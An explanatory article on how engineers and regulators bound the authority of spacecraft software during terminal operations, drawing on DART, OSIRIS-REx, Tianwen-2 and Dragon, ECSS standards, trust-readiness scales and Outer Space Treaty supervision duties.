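# Delegating time-critical decisions to a spacecraft: how people fix the objective, limit the machine's authority and verify the limits before launch

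## What the spacecraft decides, and what people decide beforehand

A terminal operation is the last phase of a spacecraft's approach to another body or vehicle, when events happen too fast or too far away for people to steer it step by step. There are four main kinds. In a deliberate impact, the spacecraft flies into its target, as a NASA probe did with a small asteroid in 2022. In a landing, it must touch down slowly and upright enough to keep working. In touch-and-go sampling, it briefly touches the surface of a small body, collects material and backs away. In a docking, it joins another spacecraft, sometimes a crewed one.

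On 5 December 2026 China's Tianwen-2 probe took its first sample from the asteroid 2016 HO3. According to Xinhua's *China's Tianwen-2 probe conducts first asteroid sampling* (2026), the probe was 30 metres up when it used its own navigation and control to match the asteroid's rotation and line up with the sampling site. It then descended vertically, gathered material with brushes and a jet of gas, and lifted off. Seven weeks earlier an uncrewed SpaceX Dragon carrying about 2,860 kilograms of cargo had docked autonomously with the International Space Station, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX cargo spacecraft docks with ISS* (2026).

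Signal delay rules out remote control at a distant asteroid, but close to Earth people can choose between manual and automated control, and they have long used both. Neil Armstrong carried out the first docking in space in 1966, manually joining Gemini 8 to an uncrewed target. Two Soviet craft, Cosmos 186 and Cosmos 188, completed the first automated docking a year later, as Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues recount in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022).

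A spacecraft's software compares measurements with stored conditions and issues the command that people assigned to the result. This is a decision only in a limited sense, but the word still fits because nobody on the ground knows beforehand which of the permitted commands the software will issue.

### From sensor to thruster

Guidance, navigation and control (GNC) functions estimate where the spacecraft is, choose a path and fire the thrusters to follow it. They run as a loop, which *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) describes in general form. Sensors measure what the vehicle is doing, with some noise. A filter reduces the noise and combines readings from different sensors into one best estimate, *f*. The controller subtracts *f* from the wanted value, *r*, and turns the difference into thruster commands. For a lander, *r* might be the height that guidance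 has set for that moment. The thrusters and outside disturbances move the vehicle, and the sensors measure again.

The controller never has the true height, *y*, to work with. It has only the state estimate, so the true error falls into two parts:

$$r - y = (r - f) + (f - y)$$

The control loop can reduce the difference between the target altitude and the estimated altitude, but it can't detect an error in the estimate itself. Suppose the target and the estimate are both 10 metres, but the lander is actually at 7. The controller computes an error of zero and makes no correction, so the lander stays 3 metres too low.

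Kelso (2026), in *Landing is only the beginning*, counts maintaining an accurate navigation solution from low lunar orbit to touchdown among the most important engineering challenges of a descent. Kelso, a former Space Shuttle flight director who later managed the development of a commercial lander, notes that guidance, navigation and control depends on several sensors doing complementary jobs. These include cameras, whose images autonomous landers use to work out their position. The European Space Agency's page *LandCam-X* describes a camera that is to film the Griffin-1 lander's hours-long descent to the Moon. Engineers will combine the images with the lander's navigation record to reconstruct the trajectory and improve the algorithms.

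Baker and colleagues distinguish this control loop from autonomy. Control determines how something is done, while autonomy determines what to do, when and where. Their example is a robotic vacuum cleaner, whose autonomous part replaces the person who would have decided where to vacuum next. In their view, every control loop in a spacecraft should have an outer autonomy loop around it. During a docking, the inner loop might hold the closing speed at 10 centimetres per second while the outer loop determines whether the spacecraft should keep closing. Delegated authority, the set of decisions a spacecraft may make and carry out without asking people first, lies mostly in the outer loop.

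### Command sequences and rules

The simplest way to run a spacecraft that is out of contact is for operators to load a list of time-tagged commands in advance. The onboard schedule releases each command at its set time, whatever the sensors read. This is good enough for a routine observation but a poor way to touch an asteroid, because the ascent thrusters would fire at the scheduled time even if the probe had not reached the surface.

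A rule ties a command to a condition. *APL Spacecraft Autonomy* (Cancro, 2010) describes the rules that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory put aboard ACE, a solar-monitoring spacecraft launched in 1997. Each rule compared one telemetry value with fixed numbers, using tests such as equal to A, greater than A, or outside the range A to B. The software checked the rules at regular intervals and issued a rule's command, or block of commands, only after the test had come out true a set number of times. On the laboratory's later spacecraft, one rule could enable or disable others, so a rule that detected a fault could enable the rules for dealing with it. Operators could also rewrite the rules by command after launch.

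NASA, as quoted by Hobbs and colleagues, defines automation as following a pre-planned set of instructions, such as a command sequence, and autonomy as the capacity to achieve goals independently of external control. ACE's rules fit neither definition neatly, because people wrote all of them in advance but conditions in flight determined which ones fired. The same is true of a rule-based landing or docking, in which the spacecraft follows one of the branches people wrote for it.

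Rules that are easy to write one at a time can be hard to review together. ACE had 64 rules, and CONTOUR, a comet mission launched in 2002, had 259. The Mercury probe MESSENGER had only 208, but the average rule had grown from 2.4 operands to 10.2, and Cancro estimates that the whole set was about 3.5 times as complex as CONTOUR's. The added complexity made the whole system harder to understand and lengthened testing. Most of these rules dealt with faults and routine upkeep, not landing or docking, but anyone approving the rules for a descent faces the same difficulty, because approving each rule does not amount to approving their combined effect.

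### The layers of a delegated operation

People first fix the objective, such as a particular asteroid, landing site or docking port. They then approve the decision structure, which is the arrangement of modes, tests, thresholds and responses that the spacecraft uses to choose among permitted actions. They also approve the authority boundary, which is the written limits on those actions. The spacecraft carries out the attempt within those limits and may break it off. Afterwards, people review what happened and may change the limits before the next attempt.

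The Tianwen-2 sampling of asteroid 2016 HO3 illustrates most of these layers. After the probe arrived in July 2026, the team spent months measuring the asteroid's orbit, shape and rotation from various altitudes. 2016 HO3 is the smallest body ever sampled by a mission, and it rotates in a complicated way. The team refined its sampling strategy, ran simulations on the ground, and flew trial descents to different altitudes before committing the probe to contact. Xinhua reports that video from a monitoring camera later confirmed that the probe had its sample, and that further attempts will go ahead only if the spacecraft's safety can be ensured.

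The spacecraft and people can also make separate decisions within a single visit. Dragon docks autonomously, but an uncrewed Dragon undocked from the station on 20 November 2026 when SpaceX's ground controllers commanded it to (Garcia, *Dragon Undocks from Station Packed With Science and Cargo*, 2026). A docked vehicle loses little by waiting for permission, whereas one still moving a few metres from the port cannot wait.

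*Space segment operability* (2025) is a standard from ECSS, the body through which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry agree common engineering rules. It requires spacecraft to be designed so that ground controllers can switch each autonomous function on or off, and can read and change the thresholds that function uses. The spacecraft must report every operationally significant action it takes autonomously. Its software must also block mode changes that the design doesn't allow, although controllers can force one in exceptional circumstances. In a terminal operation, people use most of these powers before or after the last seconds.

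### Why safe mode is no answer near contact

A spacecraft's standard response to a serious fault in ordinary flight is to enter safe mode. ECSS defines this as an operating mode that guarantees the spacecraft's safety, keeps a permanent radio link open for operators on the ground, and can be sustained by the spacecraft alone for a set period. That period must be significantly longer than the operators need to react. For deep-space missions, the standard recommends at least ten days more than the longest solar conjunction, when the Sun interferes with the radio link. The operators are responsible for recovering the spacecraft from safe mode. If the spacecraft cannot keep the link up continuously, it uses a more basic fallback called survival mode.

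Safe mode gives people time to think, as long as the spacecraft is not about to hit anything. If a lander 30 metres above the Moon and sinking at 2 metres per second shuts down its engine and waits for instructions, lunar gravity of 1.62 metres per second squared brings it to the ground in about 5 seconds, at about 10 metres per second. A cargo craft 10 metres from a space station and closing at 10 centimetres per second has 100 seconds, but it still drifts into the station if it merely turns its antenna towards Earth. In the European standard, the shortest reaction time that a mission may demand of ground controllers is stated in hours, even for critical phases.

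Near contact, the safe response is usually to move. Close to an asteroid or a station, the spacecraft backs away, either with a wave-off, in which it automatically breaks off the approach, or with a collision avoidance manoeuvre, a burn that people planned in advance to carry it clear. A lander near the ground may lack the thrust or fuel to climb, so continuing the descent may be the least dangerous option. An impactor is meant to hit its target, so entering safe mode in the last minute could make it miss.

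This is hard to reconcile with the general requirements. ECSS requires safe mode to reach a stable safe condition "from any possible initial condition", and operators must never need to inhibit it for a planned operation, even a critical one. The designers of an asteroid descent can meet both requirements by building the escape burn into the safe-mode response. Where no escape is possible, designers have to adapt the requirement to the mission, as the standard allows.

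### What autonomy levels measure

ECSS sorts the execution of planned operations into four levels. The docking examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the standard.

| Level | How the spacecraft carries out its mission | What this could mean in a docking |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Under ground control, with limited onboard capability for safety | Controllers steer the approach in real time |
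| E2 | By pre-planned operations that the ground has defined | The spacecraft works through a stored list of timed burns |
| E3 | By adaptive operations that respond to events | The spacecraft continues, holds or backs away according to measured range and speed |
| E4 | By goal-oriented operations, with re-planning on board | The spacecraft receives the goal of docking and makes, and remakes, its own plan |

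A timed list of commands is of little use at the moment of contact, so a terminal operation that people cannot steer generally requires E3 or above. The same spacecraft may operate at E2 for years while it cruises.

The level describes how much of the deciding happens on board, but not where that deciding must stop. For example, two lunar landers could both be at E3. One may shift its touchdown point by up to 50 metres to avoid a boulder, while the other may shift it by 5 kilometres, to any ground that its software rates as flat. A review board would want to ask very different questions about the two.

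A finer scale helps somewhat, though it does not supply the thresholds. *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy*, by Jones, Stafford and colleagues, uses a taxonomy by Save and Feuerberg that grades four tasks separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A spacecraft that waits for a person's command and then performs the whole departure itself would score low on selection and high on execution, a difference that a single number would not show.

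### Authority, and the trust that goes with it

Jones and colleagues, writing for a partnership of American space agencies, define autonomy as "some level of decision-making authority that resides within the system". Hobbs and colleagues, writing for the same partnership, describe autonomy as a transfer of "delegated and bounded authority" from people to the machine, and conclude from this that technical performance is only half of readiness.

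Their argument starts from NASA's technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that runs from an observed basic principle to a system proven in missions. They point out that the scale assumes a human controller, who brings values and context that no engineer had to specify. Software that takes over the controller's authority does not acquire those values or that context, and people have to judge whether it merits the authority they are giving it.

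Trust here means a person's willingness to be vulnerable to the system. Trustworthiness means the system's actual competency, given its authority and the possible consequences of its actions. By this definition, a system's trustworthiness depends on the limits on its authority. Docking software that nobody should trust to choose its own approach path may be trustworthy if it is only allowed to hold its position or retreat.

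Hobbs and colleagues grade a system on two axes, capability and trust, each with nine levels. The capability axis covers the evidence that the autonomy performs correctly, the maturity of its code and of its intended role, and how operators work with it. The trust level depends on who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable. At the lowest levels this is the designer, and then a tester. From level 5 it is an operator, who judges the system first in simulation and later in real operations, including conditions known to provoke errors. Level 9 requires acceptance by the whole community of operators.

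The trust axis measures acceptance, and people sometimes accept bad systems. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge this risk, so they keep trust separate from capability and count high trust with low capability as overconfidence. The definitions are still rough. They call them a starting point for discussion, and the software criterion for capability level 7 is identical to the one for level 3, although level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards.

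Operators who trust a system too much rely on it in situations for which it is unsuited, while those who trust it too little leave a reliable system switched off, which raises the mission's costs and makes it less efficient. Trust may be easy to lose. In a study of aircraft automation that Hobbs and colleagues cite, one pilot thought that a single mistake would probably be enough to make pilots turn the system off.

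## Setting the objective and choosing which decisions to hand over

In 2022, NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) flew a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos to learn whether the impact could push it onto a different path. Dimorphos is about 150 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid called Didymos. Stickle and colleagues (2022) list the mission's requirements in *Effects of impact and target parameters*. DART had to intercept Dimorphos, and the impact had to change the time Dimorphos takes to circle Didymos by at least 73 seconds. Observers on Earth then had to measure the change to within 7.3 seconds.

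DART's software could not work towards the 73 seconds directly. The impact would destroy the spacecraft before anyone could measure the new orbit, and the measurement needed telescopes and radar on Earth. The engineers therefore gave the software a goal that a camera could measure. The presentation *Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART)* by Sibol (2020), the mission's ground data system lead, states this goal as "Hit the center".

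### How a measurable goal replaces the human aim

According to Chen, Jensenius and colleagues (2023) in *SMART Nav*, the onboard guidance system, SMART Nav, had to find the two asteroids in the camera's images, pick out Dimorphos once it became visible, and steer to its centre of figure, the geometric centre of its shape.

Atchison, Dong and colleagues, in *Double Asteroid Redirection Test*, describe the guidance loop in an early version of the design. The spacecraft takes an image, removes the stars, identifies the asteroids and calculates the centroid of each (the average position of its pixels). It estimates how far it would miss if it stopped steering, then fires its thrusters to reduce that distance while keeping enough fuel for later corrections. The aim point moves with every image, but no step in the loop changes the rule that produces it. NASA describes the system DART needed as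 "free to self-inform". It could locate Dimorphos on its own, but it had no means of selecting a different asteroid as a better target.

Hitting the centre of Dimorphos changes its orbital period much only if people have arranged for the spacecraft to arrive from the right direction. A push along the direction of orbital motion changes the period, while a push at right angles to it has almost no effect. *DART Mission Determination of Momentum Transfer*, a 2020 paper on the planned impact, explains that DART was to arrive when Dimorphos was off to one side of Didymos and moving towards the spacecraft. The impact would then slow Dimorphos, tighten its orbit and shorten the period.

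The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. For a small change of speed Δ*v* along a nearly circular orbit with speed *v* and period *T*, the period changes by

$$\Delta T \approx 3T\,\frac{\Delta v}{v}$$

In *Successful Kinetic Impact into an Asteroid for Planetary Defense*, Daly, Ernst and colleagues (2023) give DART's mass at impact as 579.4 kilograms and its speed as 6.14 kilometres per second, and estimate the mass of Dimorphos at 4.3 billion kilograms. If Dimorphos simply absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, it would slow by about 0.83 millimetres per second. Sibol puts Dimorphos 1,180 metres from Didymos, with an orbital period of 11.92 hours, so it moves at about 17 centimetres per second. The formula then gives a change in the period of about 10 minutes, more than eight times the requirement.

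If DART had arrived three hours earlier or later, with its target a quarter of an orbit from the planned position, it could have hit the exact centre of Dimorphos and barely changed the moonlet's orbital period. The mission would have failed even though the software had achieved its goal. People prevented this by choosing the arrival time themselves instead of leaving it to SMART Nav.

The image centroid is an approximation of the asteroid's centre, because DART approached with the Sun 60 degrees off to one side and the camera saw only part of the asteroid lit. For a sphere 151 metres across, with every lit pixel counting equally, the centroid lies about 16 metres from the true centre. That error is tolerable on a body this size, because every run in the simulations Sibol presented hit within 45 metres of the aim point, and the shortest half-width of Dimorphos turned out to be 58 metres.

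DART hit 25 metres from the centre of figure, which Daly and colleagues consider very near the best case for transferring momentum. Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich (2023) report in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* that the asteroid's orbital period fell by 33 minutes, 27 times the required minimum. They attribute much of the change to rock that the impact threw off, which pushed Dimorphos as it left. No onboard steering decision could control how much rock flew off. The precise hit was therefore evidence that the guidance worked, but the success of the deflection also depended on the asteroid's material.

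### Objectives, limits, parameters and success criteria

Keeping four parts of the instructions separate helps because different people may change them at different times. The objective is the result the spacecraft should achieve, defined in terms its sensors can measure. A hard limit is a condition the spacecraft must meet even if that prevents it from achieving the objective. Tunable parameters are settings engineers may adjust within an approved range, such as how bright a pixel must be to count as part of an asteroid. Success criteria are the tests people apply afterwards.

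All four appear in DART. The objective was to hit the centre of Dimorphos, and the main success criterion was the 73-second change. Chen and colleagues report that the team updated parameters as needed between flight tests without changing the system's purpose. The team also wanted a clear view of the impact site, so they set a cut-off time as a hard limit. SMART Nav stopped manoeuvring two and a half minutes before impact, as planned, which let the spacecraft settle and kept the last images from smearing. An algorithm designed only to minimise the miss distance might have kept correcting, but the cut-off protected the images without requiring the software to weigh their quality against accuracy.

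Suppose a sampling probe's objective is to collect as much material as possible. Longer contact with the surface might collect more, so its software could prolong the contact. A hard limit of, say, ten seconds would end the contact however promising the sample looked. If engineers had listed that limit as a tunable parameter, someone could raise it to twenty seconds during a late adjustment without the review that a change to the safety limits would normally get.

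### Is there time to ask?

Once people have an objective, they can ask four questions about each decision that serves it. Is there time to ask people? Is the necessary information available only on board? Can the action be undone? Who would be harmed if it went wrong?

Light sets the minimum delay. One-way light time is distance divided by 299,792 kilometres per second, and a question and its answer take twice as long:

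$$t_{\text{round trip}} = \frac{2d}{299{,}792\ \text{km/s}}$$

DART struck Dimorphos about 11 million kilometres from Earth, where a radio signal takes about 73 seconds to travel to Earth and back. At 6.14 kilometres per second, the spacecraft covered some 450 kilometres in that time. At 193.5 million kilometres, somewhat farther than the Sun is from Earth, the round trip takes about 21.5 minutes. A sampling probe descending at 10 centimetres per second would travel 129 metres before a reply arrived.

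A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back. In that time, a lander falling freely from rest drops about 5.5 metres and gains about 4 metres per second of speed. People on Earth could still approve a choice between two landing areas while the lander was high up, but they could not safely correct its engine thrust in the last few metres.

The real delay is longer, because equipment and people take time too. Sibol's plan for DART allowed 2 seconds to pass an image from the camera to the radio, 36 for it to reach Earth, 20 to forward it to the operations centre and 10 to display it. Controllers would see each image 68 seconds after it was taken. A command sent back at once would arrive at least 104 seconds after the image was taken, and the spacecraft would have travelled about 640 kilometres in that time.

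The communication delay only partly explains when DART's team handed over control. SMART Nav took over 4 hours and 5 minutes before impact, when there was still ample time to send a single correction from Earth. But the spacecraft needed a stream of corrections, each based on fresh images, and in early simulations it manoeuvred for about 65 per cent of the final four hours. The plan that Atchison and colleagues described had set the handover at about one hour before impact, when the camera could reliably tell the two asteroids apart. On the actual mission, SMART Nav took over earlier and also steered towards Didymos until Dimorphos came into view.

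Human decisions sometimes take much longer than the signals to and from a spacecraft. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, an opinion piece about military spacecraft, describes a hypothetical warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit under threat from another spacecraft, and says commanders cannot respond because of a "massive light-time delay". The orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal's round trip takes roughly a quarter of a second. The serious delays in the scenario occur while an operator notices the threat, analyses it and gets approval up the chain of command. Better procedures might shorten those delays, so they are a weaker reason for delegation than the distance to an asteroid.

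### Information, reversibility and harm

A spacecraft may have information that people lack, either because there is no time to transmit it or because the radio link cannot carry it all. DART first detected Dimorphos 73 minutes before impact, so nobody could have included its exact shape or position in a command file the day before. The camera's images reached Earth throughout the approach, but too late to be used for steering.

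People also have information that the spacecraft lacks. For example, scientists might gladly accept rougher ground to reach older rock. A lander can identify flat ground with its camera, but it can account for that preference only if the scientists have turned it into a map or a score. If a decision depends on such knowledge, people should make it early and load the result onto the spacecraft.

A spacecraft should need more evidence before taking an action that cannot be undone. A docking craft that halts 20 metres from a station can start again after people have looked at the data, but if it makes contact at the wrong speed, no later command will reverse the damage. Even a harmless retreat uses propellant, so a designer should count it as reversible only if it leaves enough for another attempt.

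An operator that risks only its own uncrewed probe has accepted the likely loss. But a failed manoeuvre can harm people who did not write the software, such as a space station's crew during a docking or the owners of a satellite that the spacecraft might strike. Where others would bear the harm, people should require stronger evidence before delegating an action, or restrict the machine to actions that reduce the danger.

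The considerations for and against delegating a decision can conflict, so they do not add up to a score. When a cargo craft near a crewed station detects that its alignment error is growing, they all favour letting it back away on its own. The craft must act quickly on current measurements, and backing away reduces the danger to the crew and leaves another attempt possible. Once the craft is holding at a distance, there is time to ask people whether to resume the approach, and a mistake would again endanger the crew. People can keep that decision even though the same sensors and thrusters carry it out.

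Delegation may still be wrong when there is no time to ask, if the harm would fall on others. People can sometimes change the operation so that the decision no longer comes up in the last seconds, for example by choosing an approach path that misses the station if the engines fail, or by adding a holding point farther out where the craft waits for approval.

### Four operations compared

The table shows a typical division of decisions. Individual missions draw the line in different places.

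| Terminal operation | Last human decision | Choices left to the machine | Safe alternative if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate impact | Let onboard guidance take over; for DART, about four hours before impact | Which detected object matches the target; when and how to steer | None that saves the mission; an impactor that stops steering may miss |
| Landing | Approve the start of the powered descent | Thrust and path; sometimes a touchdown point within an approved area | Climb away if thrust and fuel allow; close to the ground, usually continue down |
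| Touch-and-go sampling | Approve the descent from a holding altitude | How to match the surface motion; when to begin sampling; when to leave | Back away and wait for people to decide on another attempt |
| Docking | Approve the approach from a holding point | Corrections to speed and alignment; whether to hold or retreat | Hold position at a distance; back away when close |

Stopping is a much better option for some spacecraft than for others. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues note in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* that a lander with a problem typically stops what it is doing and gives people time to respond, whereas a spacecraft flying past a planet cannot stop. They mean a lander already on the surface; a descending lander cannot stop either.

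### What people keep

People still choose the target, because the choice depends on what they want from the mission. Atchison and colleagues calculated trajectories to 38 pairs of asteroids before selecting Didymos. They compared how the spacecraft would strike relative to the plane of each pair's orbit, and considered launch constraints, lighting and distance from Earth. People also choose sampling sites, as when NASA's OSIRIS-REx team picked one on asteroid Bennu before the spacecraft descended.

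People also decide how to trade a missed chance against a lost spacecraft. Suppose that breaking off an attempt costs *C*, counting fuel, time and lost opportunity, and that losing the craft costs *L*. If continuing carries a probability *p* of loss, and breaking off is itself safe, then breaking off is better when

$$pL > C \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

For a sampling probe with fuel for several attempts, *C* might be a twentieth of *L*, so the probe should retreat once the risk of loss exceeds 5 per cent. An impactor has only one attempt, and if it misses, it fails to achieve nearly everything it was built for. Its *C* is therefore almost as large as its *L*, and it should continue at almost any risk.

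This model is rough, but it separates the judgement from the measurement. The ratio *C*/*L* depends on the mission's value to the people who pay for it and use its results, which no sensor measures. Engineers estimate which speeds, tilts and position errors correspond to the chosen level of risk and load those values as thresholds. The spacecraft can then compare its measured speed with a threshold without needing the price of a replacement.

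The model does not work when other people's lives are at stake, since a station crew's safety should not be weighed against a late cargo delivery. People have to first set the greatest risk to the crew they will accept, and only then make trade-offs within that limit. The Space Review's article proposes a similar division for military spacecraft, in which commanders define in advance the thresholds beyond which a spacecraft may decide independently. Every such decision would go into a secure record for later audit, and the chain of command would remain responsible.

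### Authorization and continuing supervision

Risk to others is also a legal matter. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the basis of space law, makes States internationally responsible for national activities in space, whether government agencies or private entities carry them out. The activities of private entities also "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". This requirement applies to a company that lands on the Moon or docks a cargo craft, but it did not apply to DART, a NASA mission for which the United States was still responsible.

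According to an essay published by the International Institute of Space Law, a State is responsible for a private operator's wrongful act in space whatever its national space law contains, so it cannot escape responsibility by passing weak rules. Martin and Freeland add that the duty to authorize and supervise private missions holds even when they use artificial intelligence and autonomy.

The treaty does not define continuing supervision, so people can dispute whether advance approval is enough for a landing that nobody can steer. On a permissive reading, the State supervises the company and its activity as a whole. A regulator reviews the plan and the limits before launch, requires reports, and can impose conditions on the next mission. The final descent then counts as carrying out an authorized human plan. This fits von der Dunk's (2025) view that technology mainly enables and enhances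 human acts, though he makes an exception for cases where artificial intelligence becomes fundamentally involved.

A stricter reading starts from the word "continuing". If approval before launch satisfied the whole requirement, there would have been little reason for the treaty to require supervision as well as authorization. On this view, the State needs some way to follow the activity while it happens, and perhaps to intervene. Massingham and Stephens warn that the actions of autonomous systems, including commercial ones, could in theory amount to a use of force and draw a State into an armed conflict. They conclude that States need ways to monitor and regulate these systems.

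Montgomery (2018), in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*, takes a much narrower view of Article VI, holding that American regulators may not use it to block private activity. If she is right, a regulator that wanted to forbid an unsupervised landing would need authority under domestic law.

The permissive reading is more workable for the last seconds. If supervision meant being able to correct each command, the light delay would prevent any private company from lawfully landing on a distant asteroid. That does not make a licence issued years earlier sufficient. A State can still require telemetry during the long approach, approval of major software changes, and a report on what the spacecraft did. These duties give "continuing" a meaning without requiring anyone to correct commands in the last seconds.

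Engineers and lawyers can easily misunderstand each other because they use "supervision" differently. ESA's *Deep space first* reports that in late 2026 Hera, a European spacecraft sent to examine the results of DART's impact, changed course "with no supervision from ground control". That phrase describes the control loop, not whether the responsible authorities were supervising the mission in the legal sense. In any case, ESA is an intergovernmental agency, not a private entity under Article VI.

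It may also be unclear which State should supervise. *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (International Institute of Space Law, 2024) reports that its working group could not agree. One member argued that the software developer's State could be responsible if developing the software counts as a national space activity, since that State may be the only one able to supervise maintenance and updates. Other members preferred the State that deploys, controls and operates the spacecraft. For a terminal operation, the operator's State seems the better choice, because the operator sets the mission's limits and gives the final approval. But if the developer can send new software to the spacecraft during its cruise, supervising only the operator would leave out someone who can change how the machine decides.

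Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching State is liable without proof of fault for damage on the Earth's surface or to an aircraft in flight. A launching State is one that launches an object, arranges its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. For damage in space, the claimant has to prove fault, which is already difficult because evidence is scarce. The working group asks whether the operator or the developer would be at fault for a failed autonomous manoeuvre, and Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, examines the broader problems that autonomous decisions create for the convention. A written authority boundary and a decision log would help investigators determine whether the software broke a limit or people had approved a bad one.

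### How delegation changes the operators' work

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) spent two years studying how people would operate deep-space missions that plan and schedule their own activities. Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* that onboard autonomy "transfers aspects of command authority from the ground to the spacecraft". Operators send goals and priorities instead of a sequence of commands, and an onboard planner arranges the activities. Afterwards, the operators have to work out what the spacecraft did and why.

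That second job is harder than checking a conventional sequence. When operators know every command in advance, they can predict the spacecraft's state closely and treat a mismatch as a sign of trouble. With an onboard planner, a small change in temperature or power can lead to a very different but still acceptable set of activities. Autonomy can also conceal a fault. If a power system weakens, the planner may reschedule tasks to use less energy, and the mission appears to run smoothly while the problem grows. The researchers therefore want the spacecraft to send back compact records of the planner's state, so that operators can compare the actual plan with the range of outcomes they simulated.

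Castano and colleagues describe a three-day exercise in which the team tried out its methods on an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. Six people took part, two of them from the research team. They used mock-ups of the planning tools to arrange observations of plumes, which are eruptions on Triton's surface. The spacecraft would make one of these observations only if its software confirmed that a newly discovered plume still existed. The tools displayed results from 10,000 simulated outcomes.

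In conventional planning, scientists argue about which observations to cut. Here they included more observations than the spacecraft was sure to complete and argued about their order. Adding the new observation reduced the chance of completing one scientist's existing observation from almost 100 per cent to 70 per cent, and the group looked for a compromise, including ways to relax the plan without using autonomy. The simulations also gave a 2 per cent chance of completing all the plume observations. The participants saw this only late in the process, and one scientist complained that a team could spend a month arguing over which to drop before learning that all three were possible.

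The researchers propose a new role, the autonomy engineer, which one of the six participants played in the exercise. An autonomy engineer understands both the onboard software and ordinary spacecraft operations, oversees the merging of changes into the main plan, and explains the planner's behaviour to scientists and operators. The researchers found that the tools largely worked, but a test in which six people clicked through mock-ups is weak evidence that operators would catch a bad decision on a real mission. The scenario was also a science flyby, with time between encounters to study what had happened.

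The study's most useful finding for landings, samplings and dockings is the JPL researchers' observation that current missions do not explicitly record how goals relate to one another, and that teams bring out these priorities through discussion. An onboard planner cannot use priorities that people have only discussed. Even a choice between finishing a map and turning the camera towards an unexpected plume requires complete decision logic, and people have to work through its consequences for the science, the spacecraft and its resources before they send it.

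## Writing the limits as rules the spacecraft can test

NASA's OSIRIS-REx team had to express its priorities as a number before its spacecraft could touch Bennu, an asteroid about 500 metres across. During the touch-and-go, a collecting head would release nitrogen to stir up loose material and catch at least 60 grams of it. On the day of the attempt, 20 October 2020, a radio signal took about 18.5 minutes to travel between the spacecraft and Earth (Enos, 2020, *OSIRIS-REx Begins its Countdown to TAG*). The spacecraft's last planned chance to break off came less than a minute before contact, so it had to decide without instructions from Earth.

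### Who held the decisions

Before OSIRIS-REx launched in 2016, the mission's leaders named four decisions that would need special care: choosing a sampling site, approving the rehearsals and the sampling, stowing the sample in its return capsule, and releasing the capsule towards Earth. *OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points* (Burns and Lauretta, 2025) describes who had authority over them. Lauretta, the principal investigator, was responsible for the mission's scientific integrity, budget and schedule. Burns, the project manager, made day-to-day decisions on Lauretta's behalf and was responsible for every decision about the spacecraft's safety. A planning board of senior team members, partners and stakeholders analysed the options and made recommendations. For the four named decisions, the head of NASA's science directorate also had to agree.

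The person responsible for the science therefore could not accept a risk to the spacecraft alone, and neither leader could commit NASA to the sampling without headquarters' approval. Burns and Lauretta are assessing their own arrangement, so their praise for it carries limited weight, but the reason they give is believable. The team went through several rounds of review to prepare a case that headquarters would accept, and they think this preparation was probably worth as much as the approval.

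Some of these decisions were easier to reduce to a test than others. Before releasing the capsule in 2023, the team only had to confirm that the spacecraft could release it and that the predicted landing point was inside an agreed area of a test range in Utah. There was no such test for choosing the site. None of the four decisions covered the last minute of the spacecraft's descent, which the team left to the spacecraft.

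### A design for a smoother asteroid

*OSIRIS-REx Touch-And-Go (TAG) Navigation Performance* (Berry, Antreasian and colleagues, 2015) lists the pre-launch limits. The navigation system had to deliver the spacecraft to within 25 metres of a chosen point with 98.3 per cent confidence. The spacecraft had to touch down at 10 centimetres per second, plus or minus 2, while moving sideways at no more than 2 centimetres per second. A faster contact could tip it over, and a slower one would give the sampling head too little time on the surface.

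The 25-metre figure was based on the assumption that Bennu had large areas of fine, smooth material. Its surface warms and cools at a rate typical of fine-grained ground on Earth, so scientists expected something like beaches. When the spacecraft arrived in late 2018, its cameras showed boulders almost everywhere. Mike Moreau, the deputy project manager, recalled that there were "no places on Bennu that even came close" to what the team had designed for (Astronomy, *OSIRIS-REx poised to snatch samples from asteroid Bennu tomorrow*).

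Published radii for the safe areas differ by a factor of two. Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues, in *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu*, give the largest hazard-free sites a radius of no more than 8 metres, while Burns and Lauretta give 4 metres. The larger figure probably describes a whole site and the smaller one the sampling region within it. Enos describes Nightingale, the site the team eventually chose, as 52 feet across, a radius of about 8 metres. NASA's *OSIRIS-REx Science and Engineering Briefing* (2020) gives the sampling region at Nightingale a diameter of about 8 metres, a radius of 4. With a radius of 4 metres, the team had about a fortieth of the area it had planned for.

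The original guidance system relied on lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The time when the distance to the surface fell below a set value showed whether the spacecraft was early or late along its path, and a later reading showed whether it was too high or too low. The software put both into a formula that corrected the last two burns. This was accurate enough to hit a circle 50 metres wide. But lidar could not directly measure a sideways error, and on Bennu the readings would jump as the beam passed over large boulders.

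The team already had a replacement. Lorenz explains in *Lessons Learned from OSIRIS-Rex Autonomous Navigation Using Natural Feature Tracking* that unrelated reliability problems with the lidar hardware had led the project to develop a backup before launch. The backup, natural feature tracking, navigates by the asteroid's own landmarks. The spacecraft carries a catalogue of terrain models. Its software renders each feature as it should look from the expected position, finds the best match in a new camera image, and uses the difference to correct its estimate of position and velocity.

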